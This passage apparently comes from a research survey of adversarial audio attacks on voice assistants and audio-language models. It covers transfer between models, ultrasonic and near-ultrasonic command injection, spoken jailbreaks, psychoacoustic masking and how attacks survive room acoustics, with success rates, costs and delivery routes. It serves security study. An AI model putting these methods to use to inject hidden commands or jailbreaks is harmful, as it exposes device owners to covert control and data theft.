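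Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer. It has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a language model with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. When sounds made against Voxtral-Mini were played to Voxtral-Small, their success rate fell to between 14% and 65%. The rate fell most for the phishing link, probably because the model has to reproduce an exact address. The link is still the clearest evidence that something specific transferred, because distortion alone might make a model answer that it heard nothing, but it would not make the model write the attacker's address.

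These rates cover only sounds that had already worked on the local model, so they overstate how often a newly computed sound would succeed. But a real attacker could also select sounds this way by testing them privately first. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points for rates near 50%, and small differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

A shared encoder seems to help attacks transfer more here than it did with images, although Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small also share a developer and may have similar training data. Chen and colleagues did not vary the encoder and the language model separately, so their results can't show how much each contributes. They also did not test an agent from an unrelated family, and they describe generalisation across families as insufficient. An assistant with its own encoder, adapter and language model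 could be much harder to attack this way.

### Poor by nature, or immature methods?

If perturbations inherently transfer poorly between models, a closed assistant with an unusual design has lasting protection against those computed on other models. The failure of the eight-model attacks supports this premise, since adding surrogates should have helped if models shared many weaknesses. The explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also supports it, because nothing makes separately trained adapters place their vectors in the same way.

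If the methods are merely immature, that protection could soon disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a different optimisation might have changed their findings, and UltraBreak's results on images appear to support this. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, also report better transfer between models that only match pictures with text, after using past and estimated future gradients to steady the search. However, their perturbations only have to break a match, not produce chosen words. Researchers have done much less of this work on audio. AudioHijack, for example, computes each sound on a single model.

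Whether a sound made against one model works on another depends on how much the models share and how exact the attacker's goal is. Better methods have improved transfer mainly for loose goals. Some of that improvement comes from making perturbations stronger or more recognisable, which raises the risk that someone in the room will notice. For now, an attacker has a realistic chance against a closed assistant if it is based on an open model or a close relative of one. No one has yet demonstrated a precise, inaudible command against an unrelated design, but a maker would be unwise to treat that as a defence, especially if the assistant uses a public encoder.

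## How can a microphone pick up a command that people do not hear?

An ordinary spoken command works on any assistant that understands speech, so an attacker who uses one needs no surrogate model or gradient. But people nearby understand it too. Several research groups have therefore transmitted spoken commands at frequencies above human hearing and relied on the assistant's microphone to turn them back into speech.

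### Three meanings of "inaudible"

People can hear sounds from roughly 20 to 20,000 hertz (cycles per second), and the upper limit falls with age. In research papers, "inaudible" can describe sounds outside this range or sounds within it that people don't notice.

| Kind of sound | Why people miss it | What it usually carries |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the range of hearing | The ear hardly responds to these frequencies | A normal spoken command |
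| Masked | A louder sound at nearby frequencies covers it | A computed perturbation |
| Mistaken for something ordinary | People hear it but take it for an echo or background noise | A computed perturbation |

People can hear AudioHijack's echo-like changes but mistake them for something else. Such sounds, and sounds masked by other sounds, are adversarial perturbations in the same sense as those in images. A command sent outside the range of hearing is different because it usually involves no computed change. The microphone restores the speech before the model receives it, so anyone who played back the recording would hear the command. The model understands the words correctly, and the attack works because of a weakness in the microphone and because the assistant accepts commands from any voice.

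### How ultrasound becomes speech

An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal proportional to the sound pressure, and that signal contains only the frequencies present in the sound. Real microphones and their amplifiers add a much weaker part proportional to the square of the input. For an input s, the output is approximately

output = A × s + B × s²

where B is small. This distortion is the microphone nonlinearity.

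Suppose a loudspeaker plays two tones, at 25,000 and 25,400 hertz, both too high for people to hear. Write a = 2π × 25,000 × t and b = 2π × 25,400 × t, where t is the time in seconds, so that s = cos a + cos b. The square is

s² = cos² a + cos² b + 2 × cos a × cos b

Two standard identities, cos² a = ½ + ½ cos 2a and 2 × cos a × cos b = cos(b − a) + cos(a + b), turn this into

s² = 1 + ½ cos 2a + ½ cos 2b + cos(a + b) + cos(b − a)

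The cosines have frequencies of 50,000, 50,800, 50,400 and 400 hertz. The device then filters out everything above the audible range, which removes the first three and the two original tones. The 400 hertz tone remains because it is within the audible range and the filter comes after the component that created it. A person in the room hears nothing at 400 hertz, since that tone exists only inside the microphone.

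To send speech, the attacker lets the voice waveform v vary the strength of a single high tone, the carrier wave. With c = 2π × f × t for a carrier of frequency f, the transmitted sound is s = (1 + v) × cos c, and squaring it gives

s² = ½ × (1 + 2v + v²) × (1 + cos 2c)

The filter removes the part with cos 2c. As Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, set out, the squared term leaves

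½ × B × (1 + 2v + v²) = ½B + Bv + ½Bv²

The constant term is silent, Bv is the voice, and ½Bv² is distortion. The distortion is v/2 times as large as the voice, or 10% of it when v is 0.2. An attacker can reduce the distortion by making v smaller, but that also makes the recovered voice fainter.

Squaring also limits the range. If the ultrasound arrives at half the amplitude, the recovered voice has only a quarter of the amplitude it had before. The attacker can transmit more power, but loudspeakers and amplifiers also have squared terms in their response. At high power, they can recreate the voice before it leaves the loudspeaker, making it audible to people nearby. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of leakage from simple amplifiers and ordinary loudspeakers.

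### DolphinAttack

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) first checked that the effect occurs in the microphones of consumer devices. They transmitted the word "Hey" by ultrasound, recorded it on a phone and compared the recording with the original. The recording scored 7.6 on a standard measure of distortion, compared with 3.1 when the word was played aloud. The word was noticeably degraded but still usable, because speech recognisers typically cope with scores below 8.

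They then tried the attack on 16 platforms, one of them a car, with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. An attempt counted as a success only if the recognised text matched the command completely. Only an iPhone 6 Plus did not recognise the command, though an ultrasonic wake phrase did work on it from 2 centimetres away.

The distances varied widely between devices. An iPhone 4s recognised a command from 175 centimetres and an Amazon Echo from 165, but an iPhone 6s from only 4. All of these systems could understand the speech, so much of the variation probably comes from the microphones and the circuits behind them. Transferring an ultrasound attack to another device is therefore a different problem from transferring a computed perturbation, because the sound has to suit the device's hardware more than its model.

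These distances also depended on laboratory equipment, which produced 125 decibels at 10 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues built a portable version by adding less than $3 of parts to a smartphone.

Some assistants check for their owner's voice before responding. To test this check, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and played the wake phrase in 89 others, 35 of which activated it. Siri checked the speaker only during activation, so once activated, it accepted commands in every voice they tested.

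### Commands through a tabletop

Objects between the transmitter and the device block ultrasound in air. LipRead, a later attack that Yan and colleagues describe, reached about 7.6 metres with an array of loudspeakers but still needed a clear line of sight. Their own attack, SurfingAttack, does not need one because it sends the ultrasound through a table. A transducer hidden under the table, which costs about $5, makes the tabletop vibrate, and the vibrations reach the microphone of a phone lying on it.

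SurfingAttack worked on 15 of 17 phones and on three of four kinds of table: metal, glass and fibreboard. On metal, it worked along the full length of the longest table Yan and colleagues could obtain, about 9 metres. Objects on the table did not affect the attack.

SurfingAttack also made the assistant's spoken reply, which would normally alert the user, harder to notice. Its first command turned the phone's volume down, and a microphone hidden under the table recorded the faint answers. This way, Yan and colleagues got a phone to read out a passcode from a text message and held a phone call in a synthetic voice. The attacker needs access to the room beforehand to install the equipment, and must be able to imitate the owner's voice if the assistant checks who is speaking.

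High frequencies travel faster than low ones through a thin plate. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation in which speed grows with the square root of frequency, so a component at 24,000 hertz travels about 15% faster than one at 18,000. The components of a spoken command therefore arrive at different times. SUAD generates speech that allows for these differences, in a voice cloned from about five seconds of the owner's speech.

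On each of six phones, SUAD activated the assistant in a median of at least 89.8% of attempts, while SurfingAttack reached no more than 74%. Liu and colleagues also measured the distance at which half the commands still worked. It ranged from 113 to 158 centimetres for SUAD, depending on the table's material, and from 45 to 110 for SurfingAttack.

The second range is hard to reconcile with the 9 metres that Yan and colleagues reported, especially since both groups tested metal. Transmitter power may explain much of the gap. In Liu and colleagues' tests, roughly doubling the voltage raised SUAD's success through a 10-millimetre wooden board from 41% to 84%. Their comparison is evidence that correcting for drift helps under equal conditions, but it is a poor guide to the greatest distance either attack could reach.

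### Ordinary loudspeakers

DolphinAttack and SurfingAttack need special transmitters, which an attacker has to bring or hide. The NUIT attack removed this requirement by lowering the signal to frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers can just about reproduce. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NUIT made remote attacks easier but, like earlier methods, delivered short commands and did not correct for the distortion between loudspeaker and microphone.

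Sirens' Whisper, which Ling and colleagues presented in March 2026, makes that correction and can deliver much longer speech. It uses consumer loudspeakers and frequencies from 17,000 to 22,000 hertz. In the main tests, a loudspeaker stood one metre from an iPhone 14 Pro in a quiet room. The phone only recorded the sound. For models that accept text, Ling and colleagues sent the recording to a commercial transcription service and gave the model the transcript. Two audio-language models received the sound itself.

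The spoken prompts were jailbreaks. Ling and colleagues scored the replies from 0 to 1 for non-refusal and for how specific and convincing they were.

| Target model | Input | Non-refusal | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.740 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.503 |

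For the first three models, the table gives the best result from four surrogates; for the other two, Ling and colleagues used only one. The paper's headline scores of 0.94 and 0.925 belong to GLM-4-Air, which never processed any sound. They show that the words reached the model and that the wording worked on it.

The prompts are text that combines a template with a string of words chosen by a search on the surrogate. Removing the string lowered non-refusal on Grok-4 from 0.78 to 0.74, while removing the template lowered it to about 0.18. The jailbreak sent through the hidden route therefore gets nearly all its effect from ordinary language.

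That route remained effective in other conditions. On Grok-4, non-refusal was 0.76 at four metres, the greatest distance tested, and 0.70 with the loudspeaker at a right angle to the microphone. With office, park, restaurant or street noise at 50 or 60 decibels, it stayed between 0.72 and 0.78, and the transcripts had word error rates of only 2% to 4%. A Hikvision microphone gave the same 0.78 as the iPhone, and a Redmi Note 12 gave 0.68. Three devices are a small sample, given how much DolphinAttack's range varied across 16 platforms.

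To test whether people could hear the signal, Ling and colleagues seated 32 volunteers about a metre from a loudspeaker playing at 70 decibels. The volunteers heard two labelled samples, one with the hidden signal and one without, and then said which one a third sample matched. Average accuracy in the five background settings, from a quiet room to a street, was between 47.5% and 52.5%, and guessing would give 50%. If only three volunteers had heard the signal every time while the rest guessed, the average would have been about 55%, so the result suggests that not even a small group could reliably hear it.

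However, young children might hear the signal even though all 32 volunteers, aged 21 to 63, missed it. Part of the signal lies below 20,000 hertz, and Zhang and colleagues had ruled out the range from 18,000 to 20,000 hertz for DolphinAttack because children can hear it.

A hidden third party would also have little reason to attempt a jailbreak, since the user is the one who hears or reads the harmful answer. Ling and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a case study and argue that the same method could deliver instructions to misuse tools. The low word error rates make this plausible, but the team did not test it, and their experiments left out an assistant's wake phrase, speaker check and requests for confirmation.

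### Interference below human hearing

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, pointed out that sound below 20 hertz is also inaudible and that attackers might use it. In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, using a signal between 5 and 20 hertz that switches on and off, on six audio-language models. The signal carries no command and only makes the models worse at understanding audio.

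The largest drop was in a test of recognising emotion in speech, where StepAudio2's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. On a broader set of questions about speech, sounds and music, the models lost 11 to 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues built the waveform using Qwen2.5-Omni and applied it unchanged to the other five models.

Such transfer is less remarkable here because random noise of equal energy did nearly as well as the computed perturbation. Across 18 combinations of model and task, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower under the designed signal than under the noise, a difference that was not statistically significant. The signal therefore seems to work mainly as jamming, and its advantage over noise is that people supposedly cannot hear it.

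Such slow vibrations may disturb a speech model through its spectrogram. A 25-millisecond window covers half a cycle of a 20 hertz wave, so a strong wave appears as a steep slope, which spreads energy into many frequency bands. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' attention to the audio fell under attack, but they did not establish the cause.

The evidence for a physical attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues added the interference to the digital recording and never played it to a microphone. They set its average amplitude to 4 without naming a unit. If their recordings run from −1 to 1, as audio files usually do, the interference is several times stronger than the largest value the file can hold, and it would overload a real microphone channel.

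In one study, 112 listeners rated the noise in the altered recordings at 1.33 on a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable), compared with 1.17 for clean recordings. But they listened through ordinary headphones and loudspeakers, which reproduce the interference's low frequencies poorly, so the ratings may partly reflect how little of it the equipment played. Someone near a source strong enough to disrupt a microphone might well feel the vibration or hear objects rattle.

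### A computed perturbation sent by ultrasound

Speech recognisers make more errors on commands sent by ultrasound when the user is talking. Li and colleagues transmitted ten commands to four phones and measured character error rate, the share of characters that a recogniser gets wrong. The rate was 10.8% for the commands alone and 96% when a person's voice reached the phone at the same time. Li and colleagues believe that the voice alters every sample of the hidden command when the two signals mix.

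The VRIFLE attack sends a computed perturbation by ultrasound instead of a spoken command. The sound that the microphone recovers isn't like speech, and the demonstration page, Zhejiang University's *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), compares it to rifle fire. When this sound combines with whatever the user is saying, the recogniser outputs the attacker's command. A second perturbation then keeps the rest of the user's sentence, such as a longer request or a correction, out of the transcript.

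Ultrasound removes the main restriction on perturbations of audible sound, which is that they must be small enough for people not to notice. To measure how much this helps an attacker, Li and colleagues computed perturbations with different limits on each sample, on a scale from −1 to 1, and tested them in simulation on 29,150 recorded user commands.

| Largest change per sample | Changed to the attacker's command | Silenced |
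|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 94% |

Even the smallest of these budgets equals WhisperInject's, and a bystander would probably hear a perturbation that large. Overriding any sentence from any speaker evidently takes a large budget, and an attacker restricted to audible sound could use it only by making an obvious noise.

The perturbation also has to work after the microphone distorts it, and this distortion affects its fine structure more than it affects speech. Li and colleagues therefore included a model of the ultrasonic path in the search. With this model, the attack succeeded in all 120 physical trials at four metres. When they replaced the model with a simple filter, 26 of 120 trials succeeded, and without any correction none did. With a laboratory transmitter, the full version succeeded in every trial up to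 nine metres and in 88.7% of trials at ten.

VRIFLE's ability to override the user depends on conditions that an attacker may not be able to meet. Li and colleagues had white-box access to the target, an open speech recogniser called DeepSpeech2. They did not test an audio-language model, and the attack may not transfer to other models. The equipment has to listen for the user's voice and start transmitting within 100 milliseconds, the longest delay the search allowed for. The perturbation should also fit the phone's microphone. One made for a Xiaomi phone worked in 94% of trials on a Google Pixel but in only 32% on an iPhone 14 Pro.

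### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

An attacker without ultrasound can use psychoacoustic masking to hide a command. The inner ear separates sound into overlapping frequency bands, and a loud sound in one band makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds in that band and its neighbours. A strong tone at 1,000 hertz, for example, can hide a much weaker one at 1,100 hertz that would be easy to hear on its own. The effect reaches further towards higher frequencies than lower ones and lasts for a moment after the loud sound stops. MP3 compression relies on it to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear.

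For an attack, masking replaces the single limit on every sample with one that varies over frequency and time. The attacker calculates a threshold θ from the host recording, meaning the level below which an added sound at frequency f and time t goes unheard, and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σ max(0, P(f, t) − θ(f, t)), summed over all frequencies and times

P is the level of the perturbation. The penalty is zero wherever the perturbation stays under the threshold, so the search puts more energy into the loud parts of the host recording and less into the pauses. The perturbation can then have much more total energy than a uniform limit would allow at the same audibility.

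Filtering weakens such a perturbation, and the attacker can't fully compensate without making it audible, because it is already as loud as masking can hide. Suppose a filter removes frequencies that accounted for half of the perturbation's effect on the model. To restore the full effect, the attacker would have to roughly double the amplitude of the rest. This raises it by 6 decibels, which makes it audible wherever it was just below the masking threshold. Filtering harms the host recording much less, because people can follow speech or music with many of its frequencies missing. MP3 compression is particularly damaging to the perturbation because it discards the kind of detail in which the perturbation is hidden.

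A filter can remove the perturbation, but it can also make it audible. A small loudspeaker, for example, reproduces little bass, so if a bass note was masking a perturbation at slightly higher frequencies, the note may disappear while the perturbation remains. The attacker calculated the masking threshold θ for the file, and it no longer holds for the sound the loudspeaker produces.

Attackers can allow for filters during the search, but a perturbation that has to work in more situations generally has to be stronger. Li and colleagues saw this when they reproduced a masking attack by Qin and co-workers. The signal-to-noise ratio was 22 decibels for a perturbation that had to change one user command and 17 decibels for one that had to change any of five, so the second had about three times as much power relative to the speech. Of the two masking attacks listed in their overview of earlier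 work, one did not work through the air, and Qin and co-workers did not report a distance at which the other worked.

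## Does the perturbation survive the trip through a room?

Ordinary speech remains intelligible after a loudspeaker plays it, a room adds echoes and a microphone records it. A computed perturbation goes through the same steps, but its effect depends on how thousands of small changes add up, and each step alters those changes.

### What happens between the file and the model

The loudspeaker and microphone each strengthen some frequencies relative to others, and the room adds echoes and background noise. The attacker also does not choose when the recording starts. Qwen3-Omni, for example, measures the spectrum in windows that start every 10 milliseconds. If the recording starts 5 milliseconds later than the attacker assumed, every window covers a different stretch of the waveform. The device may then suppress noise, by turning down whatever resembles steady background sound, and compress the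 recording before sending it to a server. Both steps discard faint detail, which may include the perturbation.

Echoes are especially hard to predict. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, use the room impulse response, the pattern of echoes after a single sharp click, to approximate the recorded signal y from the played signal x:

y(n) = Σ h(k) × x(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

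Here n is the sample number, and h(k) is how strongly sound played k samples earlier reaches the microphone. These values depend on the room's size and walls, the furniture and people inside, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Chen and colleagues used the same operation to disguise AudioHijack's perturbation as echo, but an attacker cannot control the echoes in the victim's room.

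A single echo is enough to show the scale of the problem. Suppose a wall reflects the sound at 30% of its direct amplitude, along a path 1.7 metres longer than the direct one. The echo arrives about 5 milliseconds late, which is 80 samples at 16,000 samples a second:

y(n) = x(n) + 0.3 × x(n − 80)

If the current sample is 0.20 and an echo adds the sample from 80 samples earlier, −0.40, at 0.3 times its amplitude, the microphone records 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. A perturbation 31 decibels below a recording whose loudest sample is 0.5 changes no sample by more than about 0.014, so the echo's change of 0.12 is more than eight times as large. A real room adds many such echoes.

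Speech models can recognise ordinary words despite echoes of this size, so the size alone does not defeat the attack. But the echo also changes the shape of the perturbation. A 100 hertz tone completes half a cycle in the 5 milliseconds before its echo arrives, so the echo is inverted and reduces the tone to 70% of its amplitude. A 200 hertz tone completes a full cycle in that time, so its echo raises it to 130%. This pattern repeats at higher frequencies, so the parts of the perturbation no longer have the relative strengths set by the search.

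### A perfect score that a loudspeaker undid

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, by feeding it audio files directly instead of playing them in a room. They had white-box access to the model. For each of 100 recordings they chose ten false sentences, and in all 1,000 cases they made DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly. On average, the perturbation's loudest sample was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about 3% of its amplitude. The fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack from image research, could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen sentence, so they needed a search with many steps.

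The sounds stopped working when a loudspeaker played them, and even a little random noise added to the file could break the attack. Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations that withstood noise, but these were about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. Those that withstood MP3 compression were about 15 decibels louder, or roughly six times the amplitude. They left open whether a perturbation could survive being played through the air.

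Researchers had already met the same difficulty with images. Adversarial pictures printed on paper could fool a classifier through a phone camera that faced them squarely, but they often failed from other angles or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the distortions part of the search:

minimise the average of L(f(t(x + d)), target) over random distortions t

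Each transformation t might rotate the object, move the camera, change the light or add noise. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and labelled a similarly printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

Schönherr and colleagues applied this idea to sound, replacing changes of viewpoint with the echoes of randomly simulated rooms. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), which presents Qin and co-workers' masking attack, does the same. A simulator calculates an impulse response from the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long the echoes take to die away. The idea carried over easily because an echo, like a photograph of a patterned surface, is roughly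 a weighted sum of the original values, and gradients are easy to compute through such a sum.

### The price of working everywhere

A simplified calculation shows why a perturbation has to be louder to work in many rooms than in one. Suppose each room has its own best perturbation, all of them have the same energy, and any two have a correlation of c. If the loss responds linearly, the best compromise across many rooms has only √c times the full effect in each. With a correlation of 0.25, the compromise has half the effect, so the attacker has to double its amplitude, which adds 6 decibels. With a correlation of 0.1, the attacker has to add 10 decibels. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency in images, where a wider range of distortions generally required a larger perturbation.

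The perturbations in *Imperio* were correspondingly loud. Schönherr and colleagues had white-box access to Kaldi, another open recogniser, and played 20 perturbed speech recordings five times each in a laboratory, about 3 metres from the microphone. With moderate echo in the room, at most five of the 20 produced the exact target sentence, and the perturbation had roughly a sixth of the speech's power. In the most reverberant setting, no recordings worked when the attack simulated shorter echoes. Two worked when it simulated longer ones, but the perturbation then had nearly half the speech's power.

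An attacker has little to gain from measuring the victim's room. Perturbations computed for random rooms produced transcripts with fewer wrong words than perturbations tailored to the laboratory, and Schönherr and colleagues conclude that the generic attack is clearly better. But when only sentences transcribed exactly as the attacker intended are counted, the two versions tie, each with six successes in 60 across speech, music and birdsong.

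### Audio-language models in a real room

The most extensive measurements come from Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, a different team from those behind AudioHijack and *The Alignment Curse*. They worked in a room of 10 by 4 metres with an air conditioner, a ticking clock and traffic outside. One loudspeaker played an ordinary question, a smart speaker played the attack as soon as the question ended, and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded both. The attack succeeded if the model began its reply with a fixed, rude refusal. Averaged over eight open models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets, the results were:

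| Distance to the phone | Success per try | Success at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 78% (66–84%) | 99% (94–100%) |
| 2 metres | 60% (40–68%) | 81% (40–92%) |
| 3 metres | 37% (22–44%) | 60% (30–70%) |

Distance weakens the direct sound but not the room's echoes and noise, so the perturbation arrives less intact from farther away. Ling and colleagues' near-ultrasonic speech worked almost as well at four metres as at one, presumably because ordinary words tolerate distortion better than perturbations do.

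Repeating the attack helps less than it would if the tries were independent. At 3 metres, 37% of tries succeeded. Ten independent tries at that rate would almost always include a success, but only 60% of the attacks ever worked. For Qwen-Audio at 2 metres, the success rate per try and the share of attacks that ever worked are both 40%, so each attack worked either every time or never.

Without simulated echoes, the attack never worked through the air on Qwen-Audio, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. With them, it worked at least once in ten tries for every question when the two loudspeakers were on opposite sides of the phone, and for 70% of questions when they were on the same side. Chen and colleagues also tested a jailbreak in which a user plays harmful requests from 2 metres away, and 88% of the requests succeeded at least once. No requests succeeded in the same test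 with the earlier method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which does not account for room acoustics.

However, anyone nearby would have noticed these sounds and could have understood them, because the perturbation was added to a spoken order to give the rude reply. Chen and colleagues also made versions hidden in music, sound effects or harmless speech, but they didn't use these disguises in the room tests.

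Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with short bursts of noise instead of spoken commands. With white-box access to the model, they computed noise that made it output phrases such as an assistant's wake phrase. They played the noise on a Chromebook and recorded it with an iPhone 15. The noise never worked when they computed it without simulated distortions, or when they simulated only time shifts and background noise. Success rose to 70% when they simulated time shifts and deleted random frequency bands, and to 100% when they combined all three distortions.

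The 100% figure is weak evidence of how often the noise would work if someone played it again, because it comes from ten replies sampled from the model, apparently for the same recording. Sadasivan and colleagues simulated no echoes and do not report the distance or the room, so the laptop may have been right beside the phone. They call the noise stealthy but report no listening test, and its limit of 0.1 on each audio sample is 100 times the level that listeners in *I am bad* could not hear.

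They also processed the noise in ways that a device's software might:

| Processing | Noise fed in as a file | Noise recorded by the phone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise suppression at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise suppression at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Compression with EnCodec, a neural network | 0–50% | 0% |

Playback through the air seems to have left the perturbation with little margin, so modest further processing defeated it. The test covered a single target phrase, and Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects such processing can include it in the search for a perturbation.

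Making a speech recogniser mishear a sentence is much easier than making it output a transcript the attacker chose. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which a loudspeaker played 100 spoken sentences to smartphones indoors. The recogniser got 7% of the words wrong in the clean versions and 78% in the perturbed ones. The clean versions went through the same loudspeaker, room and phones, so the equipment alone can't explain the difference.

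### Does hiding a perturbation make it fragile?

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, found that a perturbation made with a mild masking penalty survived a room better than one made without it. One would expect the reverse, because a perturbation that has to stay below the masking threshold has less energy. He played each version ten times from a small portable speaker to a laptop's built-in microphone. The exact target sentence appeared in four of the ten playings with the mild penalty and in none without a penalty, and the share of wrong words was 9% and 44% respectively.

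The improvement may come from extra computing and have little to do with masking. The program tightened the penalty only after the perturbation had worked in every simulated room, and then kept searching. The masked version therefore took 11.5 hours to compute, while the unmasked one took an hour. Protopopov did not run an unmasked search for the same length of time.

His other comparisons show which distortions mattered. When he left out the simulated rooms, the masked attack never worked. It worked only once in ten playings when he left out the time shifts, and only twice in ten when he left out the loudspeaker and microphone. With so few playings, those last two results are too close to rank.

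The perturbation remained audible as noise. Protopopov tightened the penalty over about two days of computing, but the number of steps needed grew exponentially, and he stopped before the noise disappeared. He doesn't give a distance or describe the room. His experiment doesn't show whether a perturbation can be both robust and inaudible, but finding one this way would evidently take far more computing than finding a noisy one.

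### Strong results obtained only from files

Several of the most striking results of 2025 and 2026 come from audio files, not sound played through a loudspeaker. These include the success rates for AudioHijack and for Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack, and the near-perfect results in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* for sounds disguised as music or harmless speech. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* also reports that attacks transferred to OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, but this test was separate from those in the room.

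*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixed disguised spoken commands, rather than computed perturbations, into a user's speech. The attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in tests that used generated recordings and simulated tools. The researchers also tested some attacks in real surroundings and on a commercial phone, but they describe their distance and angle results as case-level evidence for the devices and settings they used.

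Carlini and Wagner's attack worked every time on audio files but never when played through a loudspeaker. A high success rate on files is therefore a poor guide to the success rate in a room, although none of these attacks necessarily fails there.

### Microphones compared with cameras

Each pixel in a camera receives light from one small part of the scene, so a lamp or a poster beside the printed turtle has little effect on the turtle's pixels. A microphone adds up all the sound that reaches it, including other voices and echoes of the attack itself. The turtle also keeps its pattern, so the camera can photograph it again, whereas a sound passes once. The gap between 82 of 100 photographs and five of 20 recordings also reflects different goals, since the turtle needed only one wrong label and the recordings in *Imperio* needed a whole sentence without an error.

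Sound also gives the attacker advantages over images. A printed pattern works only if someone points a camera at it, whereas Liu and colleagues describe audio interfaces as passive, omnidirectional sensors that monitor their surroundings without any action by the user. One loudspeaker can reach several of them at once.

Sound also travels around obstacles. Schönherr and colleagues put their loudspeaker under a table in two rooms and outside the third, an office, with the door open. One of 60 perturbed recordings was transcribed exactly as intended, compared with four of 60 when nothing stood in the way. These numbers are too small to show how much the obstacles weakened the attack, but the one success came from the loudspeaker outside the office, where nobody sitting by the microphone would have seen it.

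## What access does an attacker have in a home and in a car?

A loudspeaker outside the door can get a sound to the microphone, but the attack works only if the assistant is listening at that moment and can do something useful to the attacker, and if no one nearby stops it in time. How hard this is depends largely on how the sound reaches the microphone.

### Six routes to an assistant

| Route | What the attacker must control | Does the sound cross the air to the assistant? | Can it reach many people at once? |
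|---|---|---|---|
| Media the user plays | A video, song or podcast that the user chooses | Yes, unless the user gives the assistant the file | Yes |
| A device nearby | A phone, laptop or speaker within range of the microphone | Yes | Only with control of many devices |
| A call or meeting | One participant's audio | Only if someone has the call on a loudspeaker near the assistant | Everyone on the call |
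| A person at the window or in the next vehicle | A loudspeaker or ultrasonic transmitter close to the victim | Yes, often through glass | No |
| Radio | A station, or a programme that it carries | Yes | Yes |
| Files the assistant fetches | A web page, message or attachment with sound in it | No | Yes |

Chen and colleagues designed AudioHijack for people who give an assistant a recording and ask about it. The user might upload a conversation or refer to an online video. A meeting assistant such as Zoom's AI Companion receives every participant's audio, and a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw can fetch sound from web pages and messages. In these cases the sound can reach the model as data, without distortion from a loudspeaker or a room's acoustics. The assistant is also already running, so the attacker doesn't need the wake phrase.

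An attacker may not need to hide the perturbation in a file that an agent fetches by itself. If nobody plays the recording aloud, nobody hears the hiss that would reveal the perturbation in a living room, so it can be much larger. The risk then depends on where the agent looks for material and which accounts it can use, and depends little on the home itself.

Media that people play aloud can reach many more microphones, but under worse conditions. The University of Texas at San Antonio says its near-ultrasonic attack, NUIT, works through a YouTube video that the victim watches on a laptop or mobile device. For Sirens' Whisper, Ling and colleagues assume that the sound comes from media the user starts or from a nearby loudspeaker, and that the attacker has one try. An attacker who relies on people to play the media doesn't choose the room or the volume and doesn't know whether an assistant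 is there.

A large audience can make up for this. If N people play the video, a fraction a of them have a suitable assistant within range, and the attack works on a fraction s of those, the expected number of victims is

N × a × s

Suppose, with invented values, that a video is played 100,000 times, 10% of plays reach an assistant (a) and 1% of those attacks succeed (s). The attack would then work against 100 people, though a 1% success rate would be of little use against one chosen household. It would also fail on the other 9,900 assistants, and some of their owners might notice an odd reply and report the video.

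Call software that samples audio 16,000 times a second cannot carry frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so an attacker cannot send ultrasonic or near-ultrasonic commands through it. A perturbation within the speech band can get through, although compression and noise suppression may weaken it. The other participants also hear the recording that contains the perturbation, so the recording has to fit the conversation.

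An attacker outside the window can choose when to attack and perhaps see whether anyone is home, but has to bring equipment to each household in person.

### A smart speaker that obeyed itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Amazon Echo would follow spoken commands in audio it was playing itself. They used this to take over Echo speakers without placing a loudspeaker of their own in the room.

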